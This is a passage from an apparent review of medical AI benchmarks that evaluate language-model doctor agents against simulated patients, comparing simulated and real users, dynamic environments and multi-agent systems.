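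A model might also do better when it talks to a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 as the doctor scored 38% with a GPT-4 patient and 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient. Schmidgall and colleagues had expected a more informative patient to help more. They suspect that communication between different models cancelled part of the benefit, and they recommend testing each doctor agent with several patient models.

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) found more stable results in a test of referral to hospital departments. Three physicians played patients, and GPT-4o resembled them more closely than the other models. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-4o as the patient, the doctor agents' accuracy followed much the same pattern. This supports comparisons between doctor agents, although both patient models could have the same faults. Physicians know which details matter, so a model that resembles a physician playing a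 patient may still give more relevant details than a member of the public would.

### Patients and doctors with a bias

AgentClinic's software can add one of 23 biases to the patient's or doctor's instructions. Some are cognitive biases, or errors of reasoning. For example, internet research may have convinced a patient that the illness is cancer, or a recent case may influence a doctor too much. Others are implicit biases, which concern social groups. One prompt makes the patient uncomfortable with the doctor's sexual orientation and adds "you do not trust their judgment".

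GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias. It fell by less than two points when the doctor had one, or when either had an implicit bias. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias, to 35% when the patient had one, and to about 33% on average with implicit biases. In the dialogues where Mixtral did worse, Schmidgall and colleagues saw it fixate on a recent diagnosis and ignore new symptoms, or hesitate to order necessary tests.

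GPT-4's small losses don't prove that it is unbiased. In the gender-bias runs, it openly refused to act out the bias in 25 of 215 dialogues, so the bias couldn't affect those diagnoses. These refusals are too few to explain the small losses on their own. If they were equally common for every bias, excluding them would raise the average loss only from 1.5 points to about 1.7. GPT-4 may also have expressed some biases too weakly to affect the diagnosis, but the researchers didn't measure how strongly it expressed them.

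After each consultation, the patient agent used a 1-to-10 scale to rate its confidence in the doctor, its willingness to follow the treatment and its willingness to see the same doctor again. A patient convinced of its own diagnosis rated confidence 4.7 points lower, treatment 1 point lower and a return visit 2 points lower. The other cognitive biases had little effect. Implicit biases lowered all three ratings, and a bias about the doctor's education had the most consistent effect.

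These results are partly circular, because the researchers told some patients to distrust the doctor and then asked how much they trusted the doctor. The scale's points had no descriptions, and nobody checked whether the same dialogue would get the same rating twice. The ratings could still help compare two doctor agents that face the same distrustful patient, since a difference might show that one handled the distrust better, but they can't show how much a real patient would trust either agent.

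### Real people on the same task

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested real and simulated users on the same medical scenarios. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. One of the ten scenarios described a pulmonary embolism. Participants had to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

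Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. Using a prompt similar to those in the benchmarks, they instructed GPT-4o to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

| Who gave the answer | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
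|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user, helped by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person, helped by a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people who used a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with real people, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers.

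Only the first of these losses has a counterpart in AgentClinic, which scores the doctor agent's diagnosis and not how the patient interprets it. The participants also chose what to tell the model, whereas a doctor agent is supposed to lead the questioning. The 34.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how a doctor agent would do with real patients.

The simulated users were a poor guide to which scenarios real users would find difficult. When simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than another for the course of action, real users scored only about 6 to 10 points higher. This is partly because in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated users got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong, which made their scores more spread out than the real ones. For naming conditions, there was no visible relation between simulated and real scores.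 These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't support the idea that simulated users can replace real ones.

The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were healthy people acting out a scenario, without the fear or pain of a real emergency. Even so, they varied much more than the simulated users did.

Simulated patients also talk differently from people. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 21 consultations about breathing problems in which actors played the patients. They gave ten models the same facts and had them reply to the doctors' questions from those consultations, 1,095 turns in all. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, with 11.8 and 13.2, but Mixtral, one of the patient models in AgentClinic, averaged 89.7.

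All ten models stayed closer to the content of the doctor's question than the actors did, which fits the complaint that AgentClinic's patient repeats the question. The models also used fewer fillers and hesitations. Such replies may be easier for a doctor agent to interpret, but this study didn't test that, because the doctor's side of the conversation was fixed.

Outside medicine, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of an AI agent that handles retail orders. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the customer. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with real customers in the United States 39% of the time.

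The agent succeeded with 31% of real customers on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated ones. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the researchers picked these tasks after five failed runs, and a sixth might have succeeded. The result is still a reason not to assume that real people always make a task harder. The agent also did better with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a test with one standard simulated customer would miss.

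### Patients who hold back, get confused or make things up

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. Several research groups have tried to fix these problems. PatientSim, a 2025 simulator, varies the patient's personality, language skills, memory and level of confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that its patients still often gave enough detail for a diagnosis. The revised version describes symptoms more vaguely, lets articulate patients suggest their own diagnosis, and lets talkative ones obscure missing information with irrelevant detail. Clinicians found it more realistic than the original.

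The patient agent in *ResidencyRL* (2026) reveals background facts only when asked directly, and it checks every draft reply for 11 faults, including being too cooperative.

Models score lower when simulated patients are less helpful. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) gave patients realistic behaviours one after another, with GPT-4o-mini as the doctor. As the patients became more realistic, the model's accuracy fell, as did the share of relevant facts it obtained. Limiting what the patients disclosed markedly reduced the facts obtained.

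*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured which patient behaviours impair diagnosis the most. It used the 85 of 107 AgentClinic cases that at least one of five newer models could diagnose by interviewing a cooperative patient. For each case, a language model wrote scripts for the difficult behaviours. For example, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo might invent slurred speech and blurred vision, which would suggest a minor stroke. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients because it had followed all nine scripts in a trial, while the other candidates had followed two to six. Each doctor agent could ask questions for up to 20 turns.

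The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for five of the 17 types of patient they tested.

| Doctor agent | Cooperative | Incoherent | Withholds facts | In denial | Invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
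| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |

The scores with cooperative patients are high partly because Luo and colleagues dropped the cases that no model could solve. Gemini solved 90.6% of the remaining 85 cases, which would be about 72% of the original 107.

Incoherent patients did not clearly lower accuracy, apparently because they talked more and revealed slightly more. Patients who withheld facts lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, while those who were merely reluctant lowered it by 3. Inventing symptoms lowered it by 22 points on average and was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. When patients both invented symptoms and withheld facts, average accuracy fell to 40%.

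These scripts may overstate the harm that real patients do by inventing symptoms, because the scripted symptoms can point to a specific wrong disease. A real patient's exaggerations probably fit a single disease less neatly. Withholding information is easier to relate to real consultations, since Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had kept medically relevant information from a clinician.

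Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning can recover withheld facts but can't make up for invented ones. Models that asked more questions did lose fewer facts when patients withheld them, but the effect on diagnosis is less clear. DeepSeek asked the most questions and still lost 12 points on diagnosis in these cases, while Qwen asked fewer and lost 6.

Difficult simulated patients can also disrupt the test. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients to test models that explain what to do after leaving hospital. Sessions with distrustful patients were nearly eight times as likely to fail as sessions with neutral ones. If researchers discard failed sessions, the remaining patients will be easier, on average, than the full set they designed.

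Simulated patients also respond less reliably to leading questions. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (2026) describes a simulated patient for training medical students, in which one component checks each reply before the student sees it. In the best version, 1.28% of replies were misleading, compared with 4.72% for a single model. The simulated patient did less well when the questioner pressed for a particular answer, as a hurried doctor might.

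All these designs depend on someone's idea of a difficult patient. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead used real conversations to model its simulated users on people who had used three medical chatbots. It revised the simulated users until the local experts who ran the chatbots found them representative. The users of a Kenyan diabetes service included a gig worker with irregular hours and people who trusted mainly home remedies. These details affect what a patient asks and which advice is practical, but a hospital record may not mention them.

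### Why researchers still simulate patients

Bad advice can't harm a simulated patient, so researchers can test an unreliable model without putting anyone at risk. They can also give every model the same patient, then change one trait while keeping the illness the same. Luo and colleagues needed this control to separate the effect of a patient withholding facts from the effect of a patient inventing them. Repeatability is limited because a model can word its replies differently each time and a company can withdraw the model.

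Simulation is also much cheaper than hiring actors, who need training and get tired. Luo and colleagues ran 7,225 consultations, which would take an actor more than 960 hours at eight minutes each, the length of a station in the UK's PLAB exam.

The cost argument is weaker when members of the public can play the patients from a written scenario. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the responses in less than eight weeks.

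## Does the patient's condition change during the test?

The difficult patients in MedDialBench withhold facts or invent symptoms, but their illness is the same on the last turn as on the first. Researchers often call such tests "dynamic", a word that can mean three things:

- **Facts on request.** The case is fixed, and the model sees more of it as it asks questions and orders tests.
- **Earlier answers as input.** The model's own output at one step affects what it receives at the next.
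- **A changing illness.** The patient gets better or worse with time or treatment.

AI Hospital and AgentClinic only reveal information about a fixed case as the doctor agent asks for it. For example, AgentClinic's published case file lists a heart rate of 102, and a doctor agent would get that figure whether it asked on its first turn or its nineteenth. MedChain also reveals information on request, but mistakes in one stage can carry over to the next. ClinicalBench does neither interactively, although it reuses some of the model's diagnostic answers.

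A wrong treatment cannot make the patient worse in any of the four benchmarks. AgentClinic stops at the diagnosis, and the other three require a treatment but never show the patient's condition afterwards. Hospital doctors who start a drug check later whether it is working, and a patient's failure to improve may be the first sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

### A record contains only one outcome

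Suppose the woman with the clot was admitted to hospital and given heparin, a blood thinner, on the first evening. By morning her heart rate had dropped from 112 to 90 and she was breathing more easily. She went home on the fourth day. If a doctor agent working on the same case diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics instead, her record doesn't show what her heart rate would be the next morning.

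The heart rate of 90 in the record was measured while the woman was on heparin. Without a blood thinner, another clot could reach her lungs and kill her, or she might feel much the same for days. Nobody observed which would have happened, or how she would have responded to any other treatment her doctors did not choose.

Test designers can deal with this in three ways. They can invent the outcome, for example by having a language model write a plausible account of the patient's next morning. They can compute it from a model of the disease or from other patients' records. Or they can leave it out, and either end the case or return to what actually happened in the record.

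An invented outcome may be medically wrong, and the same mistake could have different consequences in two runs. A computed outcome can be consistent, but its accuracy depends on the model used to compute it. Refusing to give an outcome keeps every fact consistent with the record, but then the mistake has no effect on the patient.

A missing test result, such as the ultrasound of the woman's leg, leaves only one gap in the record, but if the model chooses a different treatment than the patient received, the entire record of the following days may no longer apply.

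### A branching pathway with an unchanging patient

*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital in which the patient's route depends on the model's decisions. The model first works at the registration desk and chooses a department. It then plays a specialist in that department, questions the patient and orders tests. Once it has the results, it can order more tests and see the patient again, call a meeting of simulated specialists, or finish with five ranked diagnoses and a treatment plan. The model writes a note after each encounter and reads it when it plays the next doctor.

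Earlier answers therefore affect later steps more in CP-Env than in MedChain. If the model sent the woman with the clot to orthopaedics, it would have to continue as an orthopaedic specialist, but it could still order a CT scan of her lungs.

The cases come from medical journals, and the published percentages are consistent with a set of 915 cases. GPT-5 completed the pathway in 93.3% of cases and listed the correct diagnosis among its first three in 44.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed slightly more cases (94.9%) but diagnosed fewer correctly (39.5%). The seven open models completed 75% to 91% of cases, and their diagnosis scores ranged from 17% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues attribute many of the unfinished cases to models getting stuck in reasoning loops and some to badly formatted commands, so the completion rate partly measures how well a model uses the software.

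GPT-5 had the best diagnosis score even though the tests it ordered barely overlapped with those in the original cases (an IoU of 3%) and it used only 7% of the results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it ordered too many tests. The figures also suggest that a model can make many of these diagnoses mainly from the conversation.

The patient's illness stays fixed because the patient agent answers every doctor from the same case description. In the paper's example, a 72-year-old with a lump on the scalp returns after four scans. The doctor agent asks about new symptoms, and the patient reports none. The patient also denies having had any of the scans, although the medical record lists them as completed and the model then retrieves the findings. The case ends with a plan for surgery, so the test doesn't cover the operation or its result.

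### Hospital stays that follow the record

The patient's condition does change in *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), because the test follows a real hospital stay. *ClinEnv* uses 3,509 admissions from MIMIC-IV. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the doctors' main decisions from the discharge notes, and the software divides each admission into stages that end with a decision. Admissions have 2.65 stages on average, and half have at least three.

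At the start of a stage, the model can question four agents, which represent the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the records of earlier admissions. It then submits its diagnoses, medications or procedures. Lu and colleagues call these decisions "irreversible" because the model can't change them later. However, the decisions don't affect the patient, because the software replaces them in the conversation with the real doctors' decisions before the next stage.

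GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, with an average F1 of 0.31. The scores give partial credit for related diseases and drugs.

| Model | All stages | Diagnosis stages | Treatment stages | Medications alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 0.416 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.228 | 0.383 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
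| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.226 | 0.358 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.197 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.070 |

Every model did worse on admissions with three or more stages, and GPT-5.4's average fell to 0.235. Part of this drop comes from the mix of stages. According to the paper, every case ends with one diagnosis stage, where scores are high, so longer cases have a larger share of treatment stages. The stage counts and GPT-5.4's scores on the two types suggest that the mix alone would explain about half of its drop.

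The scores for treatment stages alone are better evidence that later decisions are harder. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 0.21 at the first treatment stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, while the number of questions it asked rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Its wrong decisions can't have carried over into later stages, as they could in MedChain, because the software had replaced them. Lu and colleagues conclude that models reason poorly over a long record.

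Later decisions may also be harder to guess. The paper's example is a woman with chest pain and anaemia, whose doctors looked for bleeding with an endoscope, gave her iron and later started tramadol for rib pain. The endoscopy and the iron follow fairly directly from the anaemia, but tramadol is one of several reasonable painkillers. Under ClinEnv's scoring rule, paracetamol would earn 0.3 and ibuprofen nothing. The information for the first stage also lists tramadol among her medications, so a model that takes this into account might not "start" it two stages later. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss.

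ClinEnv also gives the model the number of medications, procedures and diagnoses to submit at each stage, so the model never has to consider whether to treat at all, and waiting another day can't be the right answer.

*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also follows patients from admission to discharge. It divides each hospital stay into "courses", each with its own symptoms, tests, assessment and treatment. The 1,275 Chinese cases average 3.4 courses, and the 5,804 English cases average 5.1. GPT-4o-mini plays both the patient and the examiner, and answers only from the record. If a test isn't in the record, the examiner replies that it wasn't done.

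The records had no initial treatment plan, so GPT-4o wrote one from the diagnosis, the test results and the patient's complaint. This plan is the reference answer for the first treatment. GPT-4o also divided the rest of the treatment into progress notes, so the patient's later condition follows the treatment that real doctors gave. Medical students and doctors checked GPT-4o's work.

Hou and colleagues also removed patients who died, which excluded 927 of 5,106 otherwise usable records (18%) from the Chinese data. From the English set, they also dropped reports of patients who did not improve. Patients who deteriorate and die are among those who most need reassessment, and ClinicalMC doesn't test how a model would respond to them.

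In the main experiment, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier tasks. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest English average, 49.8%, and Qwen3-Next had the highest Chinese average, 48.2%. A medical student who answered a sample of 100 cases averaged 87.5% in English and 85.0% in Chinese. Like MedChain's average, each of these averages combines different kinds of measures, with 11 measures in total.

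Treatment scores were very low and fell further after the first course. For Llama 3.3 70B, the overlap with the reference treatment dropped from 10.9% to 5.7% in English and from 6.4% to 2.0% in Chinese. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to longer and more repetitive records. The change of reference may also contribute, because a language model may match another model's treatment plan more easily than a real doctor's.

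A second experiment on 100 cases passed on the model's own answers instead. Average scores fell by 9 to 14 points for three models in English, but rose by 1 to 4 points for three models in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suggest that the shorter Chinese cases give mistakes less room to build up. But the final diagnosis score fell in all six runs. For Qwen-turbo in English, it fell from 90.0% to 27.7%. Much of the Chinese rise came from the first set of recommended tests, where recall more than doubled.

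The scoring makes the two experiments hard to compare. Hou and colleagues write that once a model makes a mistake, they mark all its later tasks in that case as invalid. They can't have scored those tasks as zero, because Qwen-turbo chose the right department in only 56% of the English cases, which would have limited its later averages to 56%, yet it averaged 67% for the reasons behind its final diagnosis. If they excluded the invalid tasks, the later scores come only from the cases that the model found easier.

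### Deterioration written in advance

The author of a teaching case can decide what happens to the patient next. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built MedSP1000 from such cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*. Its 1,638 cases come from MedEdPORTAL, a peer-reviewed collection of resources for medical teachers.

Each case is a fixed sequence of states, such as the patient's arrival, a deterioration and the condition after treatment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro plays the patient and runs an "environment controller", which returns test results and the effects of treatment when the teaching material specifies them. If the material has no result for an action, the controller marks the action as unsupported. When the tested model signals that it has finished with a state, the controller checks the material for a next state and moves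 to it if there is one. Cases have no turn limit.

A patient in MedSP1000 can get worse during the test, but the decline is mostly scripted. Liang and colleagues chose this design so that every model would face the same sequence, as candidates do in an OSCE. A model that handles the first state badly may therefore face the same second state as a model that handles the first one well.

The score is the share of 24,602 expert criteria that the model meets, as judged by a grading agent.

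| Model | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 40.0 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 39.5 |

Many criteria cover details that a diagnosis score would miss. In one stroke case, GPT-5.5 correctly decided to give a clot-dissolving drug but lost a mark because its first dose of labetalol, which lowers blood pressure, was 20 mg instead of 10 mg. In a real patient, the larger dose could have lowered the pressure too far, but the simulated patient would show that effect only if the teaching material described it.

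The seven models averaged 63.4% in emergency medicine and 61.0% in critical care, where patients change quickly, compared with 47.8% in primary care and 51.2% in geriatrics. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because emergencies have clearer protocols. Scripted emergencies may also be easier because a model can follow a protocol and mostly doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

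Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 completed runs and judged, among other things, whether the states advanced correctly. Nearly 98% of all their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence that the software follows its scripts, but they don't show much about what would happen to a patient whose treatment departed from the script.

### Computing the response to treatment

*A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) proposes a test in which the model's decisions would change the patient's condition. A "patient engine" would simulate how the disease progresses and responds to treatment, while a "hospital engine" would track beds, staff and equipment. If the model delayed the CT scan, the woman with the clot could deteriorate. If it ordered scans for everyone, she might have to wait because the scanner was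 busy. The score would cover both the patients' outcomes and the running of the hospital.

It is safer to treat the simulator as a design until results appear. The article's abstract describes what the simulator "would use" and gives no case count or model scores. The Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard Medical School, which lists the article among its projects, classes it as a Perspective that "proposes" a digital hospital. News reports, however, describe the simulator as if it already existed. mHealthSpot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training* reports that researchers "have built" it, and NDTV calls it "newly developed".

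The patient engine is the hard part because it has to predict the effects of treatments that a patient never received. One approach is to learn from many other patients. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model, trained on more than 200 million clinical records, that generates a possible future from a patient's history.

However, realistic futures are not enough for this purpose. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so clot-dissolving drugs may be associated with more deaths in the records even where they save lives. A simulator that learned this pattern could penalize a model for the right choice. The simulator would also have few examples of serious mistakes to learn from, because doctors who have found a clot in the lung rarely treat it with antibiotics alone.

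Another option is to use an existing simulator. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a virtual-reality program for clinical training. The model plays the doctor and can choose from the same actions as a human user. This avoids building a simulated patient from scratch, but the test depends on how well the training software predicts the effects of unusual or mistaken treatments.

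### One wrong prescription in five environments

The table shows what would happen to the woman with the clot in each environment if the model prescribed antibiotics instead of heparin.

| Environment | What happens to the prescription | The patient's next morning |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Env | It becomes part of the final treatment plan, which a grader marks | None; the case has ended |
| ClinEnv | It scores zero, and the software replaces it with heparin | Heart rate of 90, from the record |
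| ClinicalMC, with correct earlier answers | It scores poorly, and the next task shows the reference treatment | Heart rate of 90, from the record |
| ClinicalMC, with the model's own answers | It stays in the information for the next task | Heart rate of 90, as if the antibiotics had worked |
| MedSP1000 | It fails any criterion that requires a blood thinner | The next state in the script, if there is one |
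| Clinical environment simulator (proposed) | The patient engine would calculate its effect | Possibly worse, depending on the disease model |

Going back to the record does little harm when the model's choice is close to the doctors'. If the model had prescribed apixaban, another blood thinner, the woman would probably have improved as well, and ClinEnv would score the choice 0.6 because the drug is related. The recorded morning is least believable after a dangerous mistake, when showing the consequences matters most in a safety test.

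ClinicalMC's version with the model's own answers could even reinforce a wrong diagnosis. If a model wrongly suspected pneumonia and the patient then improved on antibiotics, the improvement would be a good reason to keep that diagnosis. The rule that invalidates later tasks may keep such a case out of the scores, but it also means that a model gets no credit for recognising its mistake.

ClinEnv avoids this false evidence by telling the model what the doctors actually did. As a result, it doesn't test whether the model can detect that its own treatment is failing. Among the environments with published scores, only MedSP1000 could test this, and only in cases where the teaching material describes the effects of the wrong treatment.

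## Do teams of agents and extra tools improve the results?

A multi-agent system runs several model instances in different roles and combines their work into one answer. The AI Hospital, MedChain and ClinicalLab papers each present a multi-agent system that beat the single models on the paper's own benchmark.

| System | Score | Single model | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors with dispute resolution | AI Hospital, diagnosis (0–100) | GPT-4: 29.4 | 39.6 |
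| MedChain-Agent | MedChain, average (0–1) | InternVL2: 0.386 | 0.520 |
| ClinicalAgent, three clinicians from one department | ClinicalBench, CDR | GPT-4: 33.3% | 54.0% |

These gains don't by themselves show that discussion between models helps, because the teams also question the patient more often, receive extra material or make more attempts at the answer than the single model.

### Two consultations instead of one

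In AI Hospital, several doctor agents running on different models first interview the same patient separately. A central agent then takes them through dispute resolution:

1. Each doctor agent reports the symptoms and test results it obtained.
2. The central agent compares the reports, asks the patient agent or the Examiner about any conflicting points, and writes a common summary of the facts.
3. Each doctor agent gives its diagnosis and criticises the others.
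4. The central agent lists the remaining disagreements, which become the agenda for the next round.
5. When no disagreements remain, or the rounds run out, the central agent writes the final report.

Fan and colleagues call both the central agent and the grader the Chief Physician, but unlike the grader, the central agent doesn't see the patient's record. If just one doctor agent asked the woman with the clot about travel, the others would learn about her flight from the shared summary.

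| Doctor agents | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | F1 | Diseases named per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 69.03 | 25.10 | 29.36 | 30.26 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no dispute resolution | 75.49 | 43.03 | 35.56 | 33.74 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with dispute resolution | 78.06 | 47.10 | 38.06 | 35.21 | 2.41 |
| The same pair plus Wenxin-4.0 | 80.26 | 49.63 | 39.60 | 38.00 | 3.20 |
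| GPT-4, one-step | 100 | 100 | 58.89 | 46.88 | 2.30 |

The pair scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-4 on diagnosis, and 6.2 of those points appeared without dispute resolution. Dispute resolution added the other 2.5, about as much as the margin of error on each score. It also shortened the discussions, because more of them reached agreement within four rounds.

The examination score changed most, rising from 25 to 43 when a weaker model joined GPT-4. That fits the failure analysis, in which missing tests were the most common reason for GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Two consultations will usually produce more test orders than one. GPT-4 might have gained as much by interviewing each patient twice, but Fan and colleagues didn't try this. Wang and colleagues gained 17 points with guided consultations, which suggests that better questioning can achieve more than extra doctors, although they used a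 different grader.

Part of the team's F1 gain comes from listing more diagnoses. The three doctor agents named 1.7 more diseases per case than GPT-4 alone, and only about 0.5 of those were correct. This raises F1 because the average record lists about three and a half diseases. For a real patient, each wrong addition could lead to an unnecessary test or treatment.

### Similar cases with the answers attached

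MedChain-Agent repeats the same cycle at each stage of a case. Several "general agents" with relevant expertise discuss the task, and a summarizing agent turns their views into a decision. A feedback agent then reviews the decision and can send it back for another round, until the agents agree or reach a preset limit.

MedChain-Agent also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. Its version, MedCase-RAG, describes each past case by 12 features, including symptoms, test results, department, diagnosis and treatment. It converts these into numerical vectors, in which similar texts have similar values, and retrieves the three cases closest to the new patient. The agents therefore see how doctors classified, diagnosed and treated similar patients.

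Liu and colleagues tested the team with and without feedback and retrieval. All rows below use InternVL2, and the scores come from the revised paper.

| Version | Second-level referral | History-taking | Diagnosis | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.1935 | 0.4645 | 0.4367 | 0.3859 |
| Single model with ordinary retrieval | 0.2467 | 0.4732 | 0.4167 | 0.4704 |
| Team without feedback or retrieval | 0.2228 | 0.3285 | 0.4724 | 0.4341 |
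| Team with feedback | 0.2906 | 0.4222 | 0.4299 | 0.4692 |
| Team with retrieval | 0.3353 | 0.5801 | 0.4699 | 0.5140 |
| Team with both | 0.3505 | 0.5836 | 0.4804 | 0.5200 |

Retrieval raised the team's average by 0.080. Adding feedback raised it by another 0.006, which is too small to interpret because the paper lists the single model twice, as a base model and as a "zero-shot" agent, with averages that differ by 0.010.

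More than four fifths of the gain from retrieval came from referral and history-taking, while the diagnosis score stayed almost the same. Referral and history-taking depend heavily on how the website organises its records. A retrieved case can show whether the site files a broken shoulder blade under orthopaedics or trauma orthopaedics, and which examinations its records usually contain. Learning these conventions is useful in a hospital too, but it isn't the same as better medical reasoning.

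The retrieved cases presumably come from MedChain's training set, which has the same source as the test cases. MedCase-RAG also adds resolved cases to its database as "pseudo-data". If these contain the system's own answers, a mistake with one patient could cause mistakes with later patients.

A single model with ordinary retrieval scored slightly higher than the team with feedback but no retrieval. It achieved nearly two thirds of MedChain-Agent's total gain of 0.13. MedChain-Agent scored 0.05 higher than that model, and some of this difference may come from its different method of retrieval. Of the four existing team systems that Liu and colleagues tested, only AutoGen, with 0.408, averaged more than InternVL2 on its own. DyLAN, MedAgent and MDAgent averaged less.

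The baseline is also uncertain because the two treatment scores for InternVL2 conflict. If the higher score is correct, InternVL2 alone averaged 0.412, and MedChain-Agent's gain is 0.108 rather than 0.134.

The system did help other models on MedChain, raising GPT-4o-mini's average by 0.087 and Qwen2's by 0.118. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. MedChain-Agent with InternVL2 had the highest average over four sets of medical questions, 57.6%, compared with 50.8% for InternVL2 alone. But it scored 46.2% on MedQA, below the 47.7% that InternVL2 reached alone when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

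### Three attempts at the diagnosis

In ClinicalAgent, Yan and colleagues use different models as specialists for different departments. Yi-34B acts as the navigator and selects one or more departments based on the patient's chief complaint. The software then assigns the models that ranked highest in those departments on ClinicalBench.

Each of these "clinicians" reads the history and physical examination, gives a preliminary diagnosis and recommends tests. One of them acts as chair and merges the recommendations. Other agents then interpret the laboratory and imaging reports. Finally, each clinician gives a final diagnosis and treatment plan, and the chair merges these diagnoses and plans.

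| Version | CDR (%) | Human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 33.27 | 55.90 |
| One clinician from one department | 35.13 | 57.84 |
| One clinician from each of three departments | 52.73 | 59.42 |
| Three clinicians from one department | 54.00 | 62.76 |

The clinicians were chosen using rankings from ClinicalBench, and the paper describes no separate set of test cases, so the same cases seem to have been used both to choose the models and to test them. This gives ClinicalAgent an unfair advantage, but apparently a small one. With one clinician, where the choice of model matters most, ClinicalAgent beat GPT-4 by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that department specialists help is therefore weak even with this advantage.

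Nearly all of the gain appears when the number of clinicians rises from one to three. CDR requires both the department and the diagnosis to be right, and the navigator's first choice of department was right in 58.8% of cases. The diagnosis must therefore have been right in about 60% of those cases with one clinician (35.13/58.80) and 92% with three clinicians from the same department (54.00/58.80). No single model in the study got more than 54.2% of final diagnoses right.

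Suppose each of the three clinicians is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would be right in about 64% of cases, which gives a CDR of 38%. At least one clinician would be right in about 93% of cases, which gives a CDR of 55%, close to the published 54%.

Yan and colleagues don't explain how they score a merged answer, but these figures suggest that it counts as correct if it includes the right disease anywhere. A chair that almost always recognised the right answer would produce the same result, but that would be surprising when the models alone diagnose barely half the cases correctly. The three-department version has a similar problem, because the right department was among the navigator's first three choices in 83.6% of cases. Giving credit for any of the three would produce a CDR of about 50% even if diagnosis didn't improve.

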